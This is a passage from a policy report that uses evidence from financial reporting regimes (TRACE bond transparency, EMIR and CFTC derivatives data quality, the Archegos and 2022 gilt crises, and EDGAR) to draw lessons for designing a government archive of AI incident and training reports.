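When Asquith and colleagues removed the first-phase bonds from the comparison, the fall disappeared. For small trades alone, their main method gives a decline of 192% from the earlier level, which is literally impossible and another sign that the comparison is poor. They still consider the decline robust because it survived when they allowed for different trends and when they matched bonds by size and age, but both checks kept the first-phase bonds in the comparison. The reduction in trading costs, by contrast, was about as large without those bonds.

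The 2013 version had different headline figures. The NBER's *The Impact of Greater Transparency in Financial Markets* (2013), a summary by the research organisation that issued the paper, reports that in the last phase trading activity fell by 41.3% and price dispersion, the extent to which prices for the same bond differ, fell by 24.7%. The 2019 revision puts the fall in one measure of price dispersion at 7.6% for the same group, so citations of the paper need to specify the version.

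Lewis and Schwert used the same phases and found that trading volume rose. They compared bonds of the same rating and issue size traded by the same dealer at the same time, which reduces some of the mismatch. The effect on trading is therefore unsettled, but the collapse dealers predicted looks unlikely.

These economists had millions of standardised records and known starting dates, and they still disagreed over whether trading rose or fell. An archive of AI reports may likewise leave basic policy questions unresolved.

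### The missing baseline

Dealers began reporting corporate bond trades to TRACE in July 2002, and the public began seeing prices for the first phase of bonds on the same day. Nobody had systematically recorded these trades before, so researchers have no earlier TRACE figures for that phase, which covered the largest and most heavily traded bonds. Asquith and colleagues therefore could not use their main design on it.

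Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2005), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, studied trades by insurance companies, which already had to report them to their own regulators. They found that trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose prices became public. Costs also fell by about 20% for bonds whose prices remained unpublished, perhaps because investors could estimate those prices from the published prices of similar bonds.

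If that spillover is real, a difference-in-differences estimate would subtract the 20% from the 50% and attribute only 30% to dissemination. The figures in studies of later phases could be too low for the same reason.

But the largest estimate of TRACE's effect relies on the insurance records, which are some of the weakest data. Insurers made only 1.4% of the trades in first-phase bonds in the 90 days after TRACE began, and their average trade was about four times the market average. When Asquith and colleagues applied their own method to these records, they found no significant effect on how widely prices varied.

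A government could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If developers start reporting incidents on the day a safety rule takes effect, nobody will be able to tell whether the rule reduced incidents. Collecting reports for a year or more beforehand would supply a baseline, which is one of the better practical arguments for putting reporting first. Lawmakers could also require developers to hand over existing records of training runs and incidents, though these would be patchy and inconsistent across companies.

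The missing baseline also makes it impossible to measure the effect of reporting itself. Dealers reported trades in both published and unpublished bonds, so comparing the two groups cancels out any effect of reporting to the regulator. Dealers may have behaved better because officials could see their trades, or they may not have changed at all. The experiments measured how publishing prices affected trading, and did not test whether a confidential archive makes markets or AI systems safer.

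A similar experiment on AI safety would be hard to run. There are too few frontier developers to sort into 90 matched pairs. Serious accidents are also much rarer than bond trades, and even 30 bonds that each traded once or twice a week on average were too few for Goldstein and colleagues to detect an effect. A regulator might learn more from things that happen often, such as how many tests developers run before a release and how quickly they fix the faults they find. It could introduce a duty for some kinds of evaluation before others and compare the two.

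### Effects on the supply of information

Publishing trades can also reduce how much research investors do. Lewis and Schwert tested whether a bond's spread, the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of default, predicted which companies would default within two years. Spreads predicted default significantly less well when trades were public. Their explanation is that research is profitable only if an investor can trade on it before others learn the same thing. When trades are public, other investors copy them and the profit shrinks, so fewer people do the research.

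Dealers gave a similar account. According to Bessembinder and Maxwell, the main complaint about TRACE was that dealers had become reluctant to hold bonds and had stopped sharing their research with customers. Dealers also moved some of their business into bank loans and credit default swaps, which TRACE did not cover.

Rickmann (2019), in *The Effect of Market Transparency on Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies published more forecasts of their own results once their bond prices became public, especially when the news was bad. Managers have less reason to withhold bad news that investors can already see in the price. The same pattern appeared among the bonds chosen at random for the BBB experiment, which makes it more likely that publishing the prices caused it.

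Both reactions are possible in AI. The apparent decline in research partly supports Kolt and colleagues' warning that disclosure could discourage testing, and their case for telling the government more than the public. But if outsiders can already see signs of a problem, a developer may explain it first. The evidence from bonds also suggests watching for AI work that moves outside the reporting duty, as some of the dealers' business did.

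### How early results led to wider publication

When TRACE began, nobody knew how far it would expand. The system it replaced had covered only about 50 high-yield bonds and had not grown in eight years. The NASD set up a committee to study TRACE's early effects and advise on the rest of the market. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2004), the committee had ten members, five recommended by NASD staff and five by the dealers' trade association. The committee recommended expansion. The NASD agreed in November 2002, less than five months after the launch, and the SEC approved the expansion in January 2003.

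The NASD commissioned two studies, including the BBB experiment, for the much larger expansion to nearly all bonds, and concluded that they gave no conclusive evidence of harm to liquidity. The committee then drew up a proposal, which the trade association's members did not unanimously support. The association wanted more of the riskier bonds to qualify for delayed publication. In September 2004 the SEC approved the plan without that change and said it expected the NASD to propose ending the delays by November 2005. After a further review, the NASD proposed ending them, as Langton (2005) reported in *NASD to expand public dissemination of corporate bond transaction data*. The delays ended in January 2006.

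In bond trade reporting, regulators collected reports, studied them and changed a rule as a result. This is a limited precedent for AI because the new rule only widened the publication of reports that dealers were already filing and did not regulate how they traded. A rule that made developers redesign or withhold a model would burden them far more, and they would probably contest the evidence harder.

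The evidence was also limited. The experiment covered only BBB bonds, while the 2004 rule extended disclosure to thousands of riskier ones. Asquith and colleagues quote Annette Nazareth, then the SEC's director of market regulation, acknowledging that neither study was extensive enough to address every concern. Regulators went ahead because they had found no clear harm, and they used the delays and a scheduled review as protection in case they were wrong.

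If they had required proof that publication was harmless, the same studies could have justified stopping. An AI archive will probably produce inconclusive evidence too, at least in its early years. Lawmakers who want it to lead to a decision would need to settle beforehand whether, if the evidence is inconclusive, binding rules go ahead or wait until the reports show they are needed.

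## Audits of derivatives data quality

Economists could argue about TRACE's effects because they had clean, comparable records. Regulators who collected derivatives reports often lacked such records. A derivative can last for decades, changes in value every day and has many more terms than a bond sale, so firms have more to report and more chances to make mistakes.

The evidence on these reports comes mainly from audits, in which officials check whether the data are complete, on time and consistent. Most of the published figures, including the quality scores, come from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also drafts the EU's detailed reporting rules and supervises the trade repositories, so it is partly assessing its own work.

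### From the trade to the regulator

Suppose a bank and an insurer agree on a ten-year interest rate swap on a Monday. The insurer will pay a fixed interest rate on €50 million, and the bank will pay a rate that moves with the market. Under EMIR, the EU's derivatives regulation, each of them must report the swap to a trade repository by the end of Tuesday. Each report identifies the firms and the trade and sets out the terms. Until the swap ends, the firms must also report its current value, the collateral they exchange and any change to the terms.

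ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) describes the later steps. The repository checks the format of each report, rejects those that break the rules and compares the two firms' versions. It then compiles one file of the day's events and another of every contract still open. In 2025 repositories received about 53 million new or updated records a day, and the file of open contracts held about 35 million. Each authority receives only the data its mandate covers. The EU's energy regulator, for example, sees only contracts on energy and emission allowances.

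Errors can enter at every step.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The firms agree on the trade | They give it different codes, or one reports single trades while the other reports a combined position |
| Each firm files its report | It reports late, leaves out the value, or never reports that the contract has ended |
| The repository checks the report | It misses a duplicate that the firm sent to another repository |
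| Repositories compare the two versions | They disagree about which contracts they have reconciled |
| The authorities receive the files | A repository sends an authority too much data or too little |

A few wrong entries can distort a total. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) mentions single contracts with reported values above €100 billion. (SFTR is a similar regime for loans of cash and securities.) In the summer of 2020, one firm's misreporting inflated the number of open contracts recorded at a repository, and the parties took until late September to fix it.

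### Unreadable swap data in the United States

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, began receiving reports around the start of 2013. That March, Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, told an audience of compliance officers and lawyers that the data was "not usable in its current form" (O'Malia 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*).

The commission had specified what firms must report but not the format, so more than 70 dealers sent data in the formats of their own internal systems. One dealer might enter a 5% interest rate as 5 and another as 0.05. The rules called for over a thousand fields for each swap, and many arrived empty. The commission was receiving only thousands of swaps a day, but none of its programs could load them without crashing.

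O'Malia's most memorable example was the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader in London whose credit default swap positions grew so large that they moved market prices. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the trades in 2012. According to O'Malia, CFTC staff could not find the Whale in their files. The duty to report such swaps began only after the bank had lost most of the money, so he probably meant that staff could not pick out a position of that kind. Congress had required the reports so that officials could spot large, destabilising positions, and here staff already knew which bank and product to look for.

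O'Malia used the same speech to criticise several of the commission's other swap rules, so he had some reason to dwell on its failures. Reporting was also less than three months old at the time. But he described much the same problems a year later, in March 2014, in *Disruptive Data* (O'Malia, 2014). Four repositories held the swap data, and the commission had no single database of its own. To examine the market, staff visited each repository's website, requested a report and scrolled through more than 200 columns for every swap. Two economists worked full time to produce one weekly summary. The repositories also applied inconsistent tests when they accepted or rejected reports.

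O'Malia thought the rules should have been built on common standards. The commission began reviewing the rules in 2014 and rewrote them in 2020, with a standard list of 128 fields and a requirement that repositories check reports against it. Before then, some users thought the data were getting worse. More than four years after reporting began, a managing director at a swap dealer called the commodity swap data "completely unusable", according to DeFrancesco in *Beware the Commodity Swap Data Swamp*. Traders want data good enough to price a deal, which is a stricter standard than many regulators need, but they knew the market best.

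An AI law could easily repeat the commission's mistake. If it required developers to report "training compute" without specifying whether to count reinforcement learning and abandoned runs, each developer would use its own convention. Officials would then have truthful figures that they could not compare.

### Pairing and matching in the European Union

US rules generally require one party to report each swap, while the EU's EMIR requires both to report it. The second report is costly, but it lets a repository check one firm's account against the other's.

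The repository first pairs the two reports of a trade, using only the codes of the two firms and the code of the trade. It then matches the reports by comparing their remaining details, such as the amount and the end date. If the bank and the insurer have given their swap different codes, the reports will not pair, and the repository will not check whether they agree on the €50 million.

For years, pairing failed more often than it succeeded. In early 2020, six years after EMIR reporting began, ESMA could pair only about 40% of the open derivatives that should have had two reports. The rate reached 53% by the end of that year, leaving about 20 million derivatives unpaired. It was about 60% at the end of 2021, and ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022) calls that unsatisfactory for a test of three fields.

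The trade press has sometimes mislabelled these figures. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* states that repositories properly matched only 40% of trades, a figure journalists obtained through a freedom of information request. This equals ESMA's pairing rate for early 2020, so it probably describes pairing, and the share of trades that agreed in every detail would have been lower. The regime for securities loans gives an idea of the gap. At the end of 2021, about 60% of those reports paired, but ESMA put full agreement at only about 40% for loan details and 30% for collateral. Matching rates for EMIR itself are hard to find. AsktheEU's *SFTR pairing and matching rates* records that ESMA, when asked for them, replied that it had published the information it possessed. ESMA's 2026 report does not give a matching rate either.

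Some firms reported different numbers of contracts with each other. In ESMA's example, one firm reports 1,000 derivatives with a second firm, which reports only one. Both may be describing the same trades, the first individually and the second as a single combined position.

Two-sided reporting also helps officials find trades that a firm has failed to report, because the other firm's report will have no match. ESMA found about 3.5 million open derivatives that seemed to lack a second report before the United Kingdom left the EU's reporting system, and about 0.5 million afterwards. The number fell mainly because British firms no longer had to report. If a French bank failed to report a swap with a London bank, ESMA no longer had the London bank's report to reveal the omission, so the measured error rate could fall even if reporting had not improved.

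AI developers have no counterparty in this sense. The nearest equivalents are the cloud company that supplies the chips for a training run and the outside evaluator that tests the model. If a government also required reports from them, it could compare their figures for computing power or test results with the developer's. Without a second source, it would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers and the consistency checks Belfield suggested, such as comparing a model's compute with its predicted capability.

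### Small errors in long forms

A long form can be unreliable even if firms fill in each field carefully. Suppose a report has 100 fields, and a firm gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Only about 37% of reports are free of error. The table gives the share of perfect reports for forms of other lengths.

| Number of fields | Each field wrong 1% of the time | Each field wrong 0.1% of the time |
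|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If a report had the thousand fields that O'Malia described, the 1% error rate per field would leave about one report in 23,000 free of errors. Many of the errors would be harmless, since an analyst measuring a bank's total exposure needs only a few of the fields.

The same arithmetic suggests that most pairing failures had systematic causes, such as firms never agreeing on a shared trade code, rather than careless slips. Pairing requires three correct fields in each of two reports. If firms got each of those six entries wrong 1% of the time, about 94% of trades would pair, but only about 60% did in 2021.

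Errors in real reports are rarely independent. If a firm's software omits the end date, every report it produces will lack one. Such errors are easier to repair than scattered ones, because one change to the software corrects thousands of reports. But until someone makes that change, they are more misleading, because they do not cancel out in a total the way random errors tend to.

An AI archive would have far fewer reports to check than a derivatives repository. A handful of frontier developers might file hundreds of reports a year, and an official could read each one and call the company about anything odd. But with so few reports, one wrong entry could change a conclusion about the whole industry.

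### The 2024 overhaul

In April 2024 the EU replaced its reporting format in an overhaul called EMIR REFIT. Firms, repositories and authorities now use the same file format, and firms must complete new mandatory fields. At launch, repositories rejected about 20% of records, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025). By February 2025 they were rejecting between 1% and 2.5%, compared with an average of 1.4% before the change. ESMA's target is a rejection rate of zero or close to zero.

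Some repositories were also not ready and delivered important functions only after the launch, including the process for reconciling trades with other repositories. Firms also had to convert about 12 million open contracts, roughly 36% of the total, to the new format. They had converted all but 2% of these by February 2025. Without that work, the archive would have been split between two formats, making it hard for analysts to follow a contract across the change.

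In *Snap! Derivatives reports decouple after Emir Refit shake-up*, industry insiders said that the new rules had increased the number of mismatched trades. ESMA's figures from the first months are poor, but they begin after the launch, so they cannot confirm an increase. The next table combines figures from ESMA's 2025 and May 2026 reports.

| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
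| The two firms report different numbers of open trades | 34% | 20.5% | 10–12% |
| The two firms report different numbers of open positions | 55% | 22% | 10–12% |
| The report has no pair | About 30% | Not given | 10–12% |
| The valuation is out of date | 25% | 16% | Under 5% |
| The valuation is missing | Not given | 13% | About 10% |
| The end date is missing or implausible | 11% | Just over 10% | About 2% |

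If 10–12% of reports have no pair, the pairing rate is close to 90%, compared with 60% in 2021. ESMA may not have calculated the two figures in the same way, but a difference this large probably reflects real progress. Reaching this rate took nearly twelve years from the start of reporting. The first three problems still occurred at rates at least double the 5% threshold that ESMA used in 2024 to decide which faults to pursue.

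Valuations remain a weak point. The share of contracts with no valuation rose above 25% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to about 10%. Officials need current values to judge how much one firm owes another, especially in a crisis, when there is no time to ask each firm for a correction. An old valuation can also mean that the contract has ended and nobody reported it. In 2020 ESMA found hundreds of thousands of derivatives still listed as open that had last been valued between 2015 and 2018.

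The evidence on punctuality is older. In 2021 firms filed fewer than 10% of new reports late. But a firm cannot change the date of its first report, so late reports build up in the file of open contracts. ESMA found late-reporting rates above 20% in that file in thirteen of thirty countries. Its 2026 report does not include a newer rate for EMIR.

### Identifiers, validation and feedback

Much of the improvement came from standard identifiers. An analyst cannot add up a bank's swaps if one dealer records the bank as "JPMorgan" and another as "JPM London". Regulators therefore developed three international codes. The legal entity identifier identifies the firm, the unique transaction identifier the trade, and the unique product identifier the type of contract. EMIR REFIT introduced the unique product identifier for derivatives that had no standard securities number.

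Such codes need upkeep. When two firms merge, someone has to update the firm codes on their open contracts, and some repositories also delivered this function late in 2024. Codes for AI models would need similar upkeep, because a developer may update a model several times under one name or sell one model under several names.

The CFTC cut the number of fields on its reporting form, while the EU added fields to a form that already had more than 100. In June 2025 ESMA asked the industry how to remove duplication between EMIR and two other reporting regimes, and one option was for firms to report each fact only once. Regulators seem to find it easier to add questions than to drop them, which is a reason to start an AI archive with a short list.

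Automatic validation is the easiest repair. The repository's software rejects a report with an empty mandatory field or an impossible date, and the firm has to send it again. But the software checks the form of an entry and usually cannot verify that it is true. In 2021 repositories rejected only about 2% of EMIR reports, while about 40% of the derivatives that should have paired did not. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of good data. An AI registry's software could check that a developer entered a number for training compute, but not that the number was right.

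Officials also send the results to the firms that caused the problems. In a round that began in late 2024, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of faulty records had fallen by at least half for 149 of the 228 problems (65%). ESMA attributes this largely to the authorities' work with the firms.

That is plausible, but the figures do not prove it. Data quality was improving across the market as firms got used to the new format. The authorities also picked firms with especially bad records, and some of those would probably have improved anyway, since unusually bad results are often followed by more typical ones. ESMA had no comparison group like the unpublished bonds in the TRACE experiment. It could create one by contacting a randomly chosen half of the worst firms first and the rest six months later.

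Penalties for poor reporting have been few and small. EU authorities imposed two sanctions for EMIR reporting failures in 2024, with fines totalling €90,000, down from seven sanctions and €342,705 in 2023. About 184,000 firms were reporting in 2025, according to the slides that accompanied ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026). ESMA (2024) had urged national authorities to use enforcement where necessary to raise standards.

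Another way to motivate firms to report accurately is to make the data useful to them. ESMA encourages firms to use the data they report in their own risk management, so that mistakes affect them as well as the regulator. A frontier developer that based its own safety reviews on the incident records it sent to the government would have a similar reason to keep those records accurate.

### Good records and safer markets

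An audit can establish whether records are good enough for a given purpose. A missing end date hardly matters when counting this month's trades, but it could ruin a forecast of what a bank will owe next year. ESMA has used EMIR data, despite its remaining faults, to work out which firms would fall under new clearing rules. But the European Central Bank department that monitors financial stability still regards poor data quality as a significant obstacle, according to ESMA's 2026 report.

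Audits are less good at showing whether the records are accurate. Pairing and matching test whether two firms' reports agree, so if both firms copied the same wrong amount from a contract, their reports would still match.

Data quality audits also cannot establish whether reporting made anyone safer. ESMA (2026) describes better data and wider use of data as a virtuous cycle, but its indicators count faults in records. They do not measure whether banks took fewer risks because officials could see their positions, or whether officials acted sooner than they otherwise would have. A repository could pair every trade without anyone at the regulator looking at the data, and officials might learn what they needed from flawed reports if a dangerous position was large enough to stand out. Market crises, such as the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021, are a more direct test because investigators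 can compare what the reports contained beforehand with what the authorities did about it.

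## Market crises and what the reported data showed

Reports can help prevent a crisis only if firms file them, the right authority can see them, someone studies them in time, and that authority can act on the findings. Three recent crises test these conditions: the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021, the forced sale of government bonds by UK pension funds in 2022, and the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. They are better tests than the London Whale affair, which happened before US swap reporting was properly under way.

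### The collapse of Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a US family office, a company that invests one family's wealth. According to ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), it began as a hedge fund and returned its outside investors' money after settling an insider trading case in 2012. Its net assets then grew from $500 million to almost $10 billion by the end of 2020.

Archegos bet on a handful of stocks, mostly in technology, through total return swaps. In these contracts a bank pays its client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so that its gains and losses cancel out. The client puts down only a deposit, called initial margin, which let Archegos build up positions worth about six times its capital.

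Suppose a client with a $100 million position stops paying, and the bank can sell the shares for only $80 million. A 20% deposit from the client would cover the whole loss, but a 7.5% deposit would leave the bank $12.5 million short. Credit Suisse, the bank that lost the most on Archegos, had let the average deposit on its swap portfolio fall from 20% to 7.5% in 2019.

On 22 March 2021 one of Archegos's main stocks fell by nearly 7%, and others followed. The banks demanded more money, and on 26 March Archegos defaulted. As the banks sold their shares, two of the stocks dropped by more than 27% in a day. Together the banks lost over $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.9 billion at Nomura.

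ESMA later searched the EMIR reports for Archegos and found hundreds of trades with eight EU counterparties. The exposures these firms reported had risen by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March. By 26 February, five stocks made up 80% of Archegos's bets on rising prices. The number of shares in one of its positions quadrupled between late January and 17 March, so rising prices alone cannot explain that position's growth. A week before the default, the position was almost twice the stock's normal daily trading volume, so the banks could not sell quickly without pushing the price down. ESMA concluded that warning signs had been visible two months before the collapse.

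### Why nobody saw the whole position

The EU reports covered only part of Archegos's business. Most of the trades reported in 2020 were with UK banks, which left the EU reporting system at the end of that year. Archegos's reported total therefore dropped just before its fastest growth, and an automatic alarm based on that total would have shown risk falling. In the United States, firms did not yet have to report swaps of this kind.

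Regulators also knew little about Archegos as a company. US hedge funds file confidential reports on their operations and strategies, but family offices were exempt, and the EU had a similar exemption. Trade reports list a firm's bets but don't show how much money it has to cover losses. According to an SEC complaint that ESMA cites, by late March Archegos had exposure to more than half the shares of five companies through swaps and direct holdings. *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?* argues that regulators need access to derivatives data across borders to spot such a risk. A frontier developer that rented chips in several countries could similarly look small in each government's archive.

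The EU data still contained a warning, but there is no public sign that any supervisor noticed it before the default. About six weeks after the default, Ashley Alder, who chaired IOSCO, an international association of securities regulators, said trade repositories must be faster at pointing to "red flags" (Jones, 2021). When ESMA published its study in May 2022, 14 months after the default, it called the study an "ex-post analysis" and said the findings could help supervisors develop early warning indicators (Markets Media, 2022).

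Credit Suisse and Nomura bore about four-fifths of the losses, and their home supervisors were in Switzerland and Japan. An EU supervisor who had noticed could have passed on a warning, but could not have ordered either group to demand larger deposits.

*Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* reports that bank risk managers doubted the data would prevent a repeat of Archegos, because only supervisors could see the reports and the lending banks could not. In *Risks from leverage*, Sarah Breeden (2022), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, explains that none of Archegos's lenders knew the total size of its positions.

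The objection is correct about who could see the data, but reporting speed was probably a smaller problem. Archegos built its position over weeks, far longer than the EU's one-day reporting deadline. A supervisor who saw the total position could have told the banks to review their deposits without revealing who else was lending. The banks could also have asked Archegos about its other borrowing, and Breeden wants lenders to insist on that information.

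A confidential AI archive would raise the same difficulty. A hospital or power company that relied on a model could be exposed to a danger known only to officials. The law would need to specify when officials may warn outsiders and how much they may reveal.

### Pension funds and UK government bonds

Many British pension schemes have promised to pay set pensions for decades. They try to match those promises with long-term UK government bonds, called gilts, a strategy known as liability-driven investment (LDI). They borrow to buy the gilts, partly through swaps and partly through repo (in effect a loan secured on bonds), so that they can keep some money free for shares, which may earn more. When gilt prices fall, lenders demand more cash or collateral. A fund that cannot provide it has to sell gilts, which pushes prices down further.

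The Bank of England (2018) examined part of this danger in its *Financial Stability Report*, four years before it materialised. It combined trade repository data with other records to test whether 103 pension funds, insurers, investment funds and hedge funds could meet demands for cash on their interest rate derivatives if rates suddenly rose by up to one percentage point. In the worst case, they fell £1.43 billion short, about 9% of what they would have owed. The Bank concluded that there appeared to be "no major systemic vulnerability" from such demands.

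The test left out repo, although the same report showed that pension funds were the largest repo borrowers outside the banking system. The Bank acknowledged that its analysis was partial and that supervisors did not receive enough data to monitor the risks.

On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts, and gilt prices plunged. Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in a letter that the yield on 30-year gilts, which rises as their price falls, went up by 1.6 percentage points over the next few days. The one-point shock in the 2018 test had looked severe because the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points.

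In Cunliffe's account, the Bank's warnings came from conversations with fund managers:

- On Friday 23 September, managers of LDI funds first told Bank staff that they would be in difficulty if the fall continued.
- By Monday evening, their reports implied forced sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day.
- On Tuesday evening, several managers said that many of their funds were about to owe more than they owned.
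- On Wednesday, after staff had worked overnight on a plan, the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day.

The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days. It had sold them all by January 2023, according to its *Financial stability buy/sell tools*.

Conversations were more useful than trade reports here because the managers could say what they would soon be forced to sell. Trade reports record completed deals, and even a one-day reporting delay is long in a crisis that lasts less than a week.

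### What the Bank learned afterwards

Detailed analysis of the reported data came out six to ten months later. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) used records of individual bond, repo and swap trades. It found that firms with larger repo and swap exposures before the crisis sold more gilts during it, and that three firms made over 70% of the sector's sales to the main dealers. Records from before the crisis could therefore have helped identify which firms would be forced to sell.

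In July 2023 four other Bank employees estimated in *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023) that lenders had demanded about £66 billion in cash and collateral from pension schemes and LDI funds between the government's announcement and the Bank's intervention. Repo accounted for around 80% of this. They thought the true total was probably higher, because the data were incomplete.

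The table compares these figures with the results of the 2018 test. The rows cover different groups of firms and different rises in rates, so the comparison is rough.

| | Calls on derivatives | Calls on repo |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 test, one-point rise in rates | About £16 billion | Not tested |
| September 2022, before the Bank intervened | About £13 billion | About £53 billion |

The test seems to have measured one danger roughly correctly, but it did not cover another about four times as large. The repo figures came from a separate collection of money market data, so an archive of derivatives data alone would have missed most of the problem. An AI archive limited to training runs might similarly miss a danger that arises from how companies use a finished model.

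It is harder to say whether the Bank lacked data or attention. Breeden said its records gave only a "partial view". Some did not connect a fund's borrowing with its investments, and others covered only part of a portfolio spread across several countries. Trade records also did not show how quickly a fund could raise cash. The worst trouble was in pooled funds, which managed money for many small pension schemes and made up only 10–15% of the LDI market. They typically gave those schemes a week or two to send more money, but in September 2022 the funds had only days.

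A House of Lords committee put more weight on regulators' failure to focus enough on the risks of pension schemes' borrowing, according to UK Parliament's *Leveraged LDI strategies worsened September 2022 financial turmoil says Lords Committee* (2023). Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that Cunliffe also told MPs the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds. The 2018 test had covered pension schemes, which invest in those funds. Both explanations have merit, because the Bank lacked some important facts but already knew in 2018 that pension funds borrowed heavily through repo and that its test had left repo out.

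The Bank also had little authority over the funds. It did not regulate pension schemes, LDI funds or their managers, and most of the funds were based abroad. It could propose better monitoring, and in 2019 it worked with the Pensions Regulator on a survey of schemes. But it could not make the funds hold more cash. Its decisive power was to buy gilts after the crisis began.

Some of the relevant records were in the EU's reporting systems. ESMA staff have since combined reports on derivatives, securities loans and investment funds to test how sterling LDI funds in the EU would cope with a jump in interest rates. They published part of that work in 2025, three years after the crisis.

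### Daily checks during the energy crisis

Energy prices soared in Europe in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies. Many energy companies had used derivatives to fix the price of future sales. As market prices rose, they had to hand over large sums as margin long before they delivered the energy and were paid for it.

National supervisors monitored EMIR data "almost daily" during the crisis, according to ESMA. They used it to judge conditions in derivatives markets and to inform possible policy responses. In 2023, when several US regional banks were in trouble and the cost of default protection on European banks was swinging sharply, supervisors checked the same data for risks to firms in their own countries.

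This is the clearest evidence that supervisors can use a trade archive during a crisis. It also suggests that they can work with imperfect records, since many EMIR reports still had no pair at the time. But ESMA doesn't identify any decision that the data changed, so the benefit is unknown. Officials also knew already that energy was the problem, whereas to catch Archegos they would have had to notice one obscure client in a calm market.

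### Holding data and monitoring it

An authority can hold the right reports for years without using them to monitor risk. To monitor a firm's risk, someone has to add up its trades with every bank, compare the total with earlier ones, and decide how large a change needs investigating. Someone also has to be responsible for following up.

ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, thinks regulators could do much more to spot warning signals with the reports they already receive. Its *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2023) says this would take enough cleaning and analysis, and accepts that the information is not easy to use in its present form. ISDA's members pay for the reporting, so they benefit if regulators decide not to require more. The Archegos study partly supports ISDA's view, but the gilt crisis counts against it because important facts were missing from the reports.

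Monitoring also produces false alarms. EU repositories recorded 13.8 billion events in 2025, according to ESMA. If an automatic test wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 184,000 reporting firms, officials would have about 1,840 false leads to investigate. An AI authority would oversee far fewer firms, so it would have less reason to leave reports unread.

The next table applies the four conditions to each case.

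| | Archegos, 2021 | UK pension funds, 2022 | Energy crisis, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did firms report the data? | In part: EU counterparties reported their own swaps | In part: swaps and repo, but not how fast funds could raise cash | Yes, for derivatives that fell under EU rules |
| Could supervisors see them? | EU authorities saw the EU share, and no authority saw the whole | The Bank of England saw many trades but not whole portfolios | Yes, within each authority's mandate |
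| Did anyone look in time? | No public sign of it | The Bank tested derivatives in 2018 but left out repo | Yes, almost daily |
| Could they act? | Only through the banks they supervised | The Bank could not regulate the funds, but it could buy gilts | They could advise on policy, with unknown effect |

### Hindsight and averted crises

A case study can show whether a warning was in the files before a crisis. ESMA did this for Archegos, and the finding is strong because the reports dated from before the default. Showing that an official would have recognised the warning is much harder. ESMA's analysts already knew which firm had failed, when, and which stocks had brought it down. Their study does not report how many other clients increased their positions as quickly and came to no harm.

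Regulators could run a fairer test on data they already hold. They would choose a warning rule, such as a tripling of a client's exposure within two months, apply it to every client over several past years, and count the failures it caught and the false alarms it raised. They would have to design the rule without using the London Whale or Archegos, or the test would repeat the problem of hindsight.

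Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. If a supervisor spots a dangerous position and persuades a bank to demand a larger deposit, there may be no crisis to study, and confidentiality rules may keep the episode secret. That would make trade archives look less useful than they are. But regulators wrote most of the accounts used here, and they have an interest in showing that their data are valuable. Three cases are too few to tell which bias is larger.

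It would help if officials logged each warning when it arose, along with who examined it and what they did, and published the log after a delay. If an AI authority started such a log on its first day, lawmakers could later see how often the reports had led officials to intervene, including in cases where no harm followed.

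## What researchers did with financial archives

EU supervisors apparently held reports on Archegos for months without noticing the danger in them. Outside researchers could not have warned of it either, because they had no access to the trades. Other financial archives are more open. Anyone can read the reports that US companies file, and much of the country's mortgage data is public. Universities can obtain US bond trades after three years, with the dealers' names hidden. The history of these archives gives some idea of what outsiders find that officials miss, and what regulators risk by giving them access.

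### Company filings on EDGAR

US companies with publicly traded shares must file regular reports with the SEC. These reports have long been public in principle, but before 1993 companies sent them on paper, and the SEC kept one or two copies of each in reading rooms in Washington, New York and Chicago. Goldstein, Yang and Zuo (2020), in *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies*, quote a 1982 newspaper report that files were "often misplaced or even stolen". Investors could instead pay a data company. One charged $125 a month, $39 an hour and 2.5 cents a line, plus a fee for every search.

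The SEC then built EDGAR, an electronic filing system that put the reports online. The agency moved companies onto EDGAR in ten groups between April 1993 and May 1996, starting with the largest. Economists could therefore compare companies already on EDGAR with those still filing on paper, much as they later did with the phases of TRACE. Goldstein, Yang and Zuo estimate that joining EDGAR raised a company's rate of investment by 0.613 percentage points, or 9% of the average. They think easier access to the reports brought in more shareholders and helped them watch managers more closely.

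Gao and Huang (2018), in *Informing the Market*, tested whether outsiders also did more research, or did less because careful reading is less profitable when everyone can read the same report. The average company gained 0.234 stock analysts, on a base of about 2.5, and analysts' forecasts became about 13% more accurate. Individual investors' trades also became better predictors of later share returns. Most of that improvement came from the 12% of investors in the sample who traded online, which makes it more likely that EDGAR was the cause.

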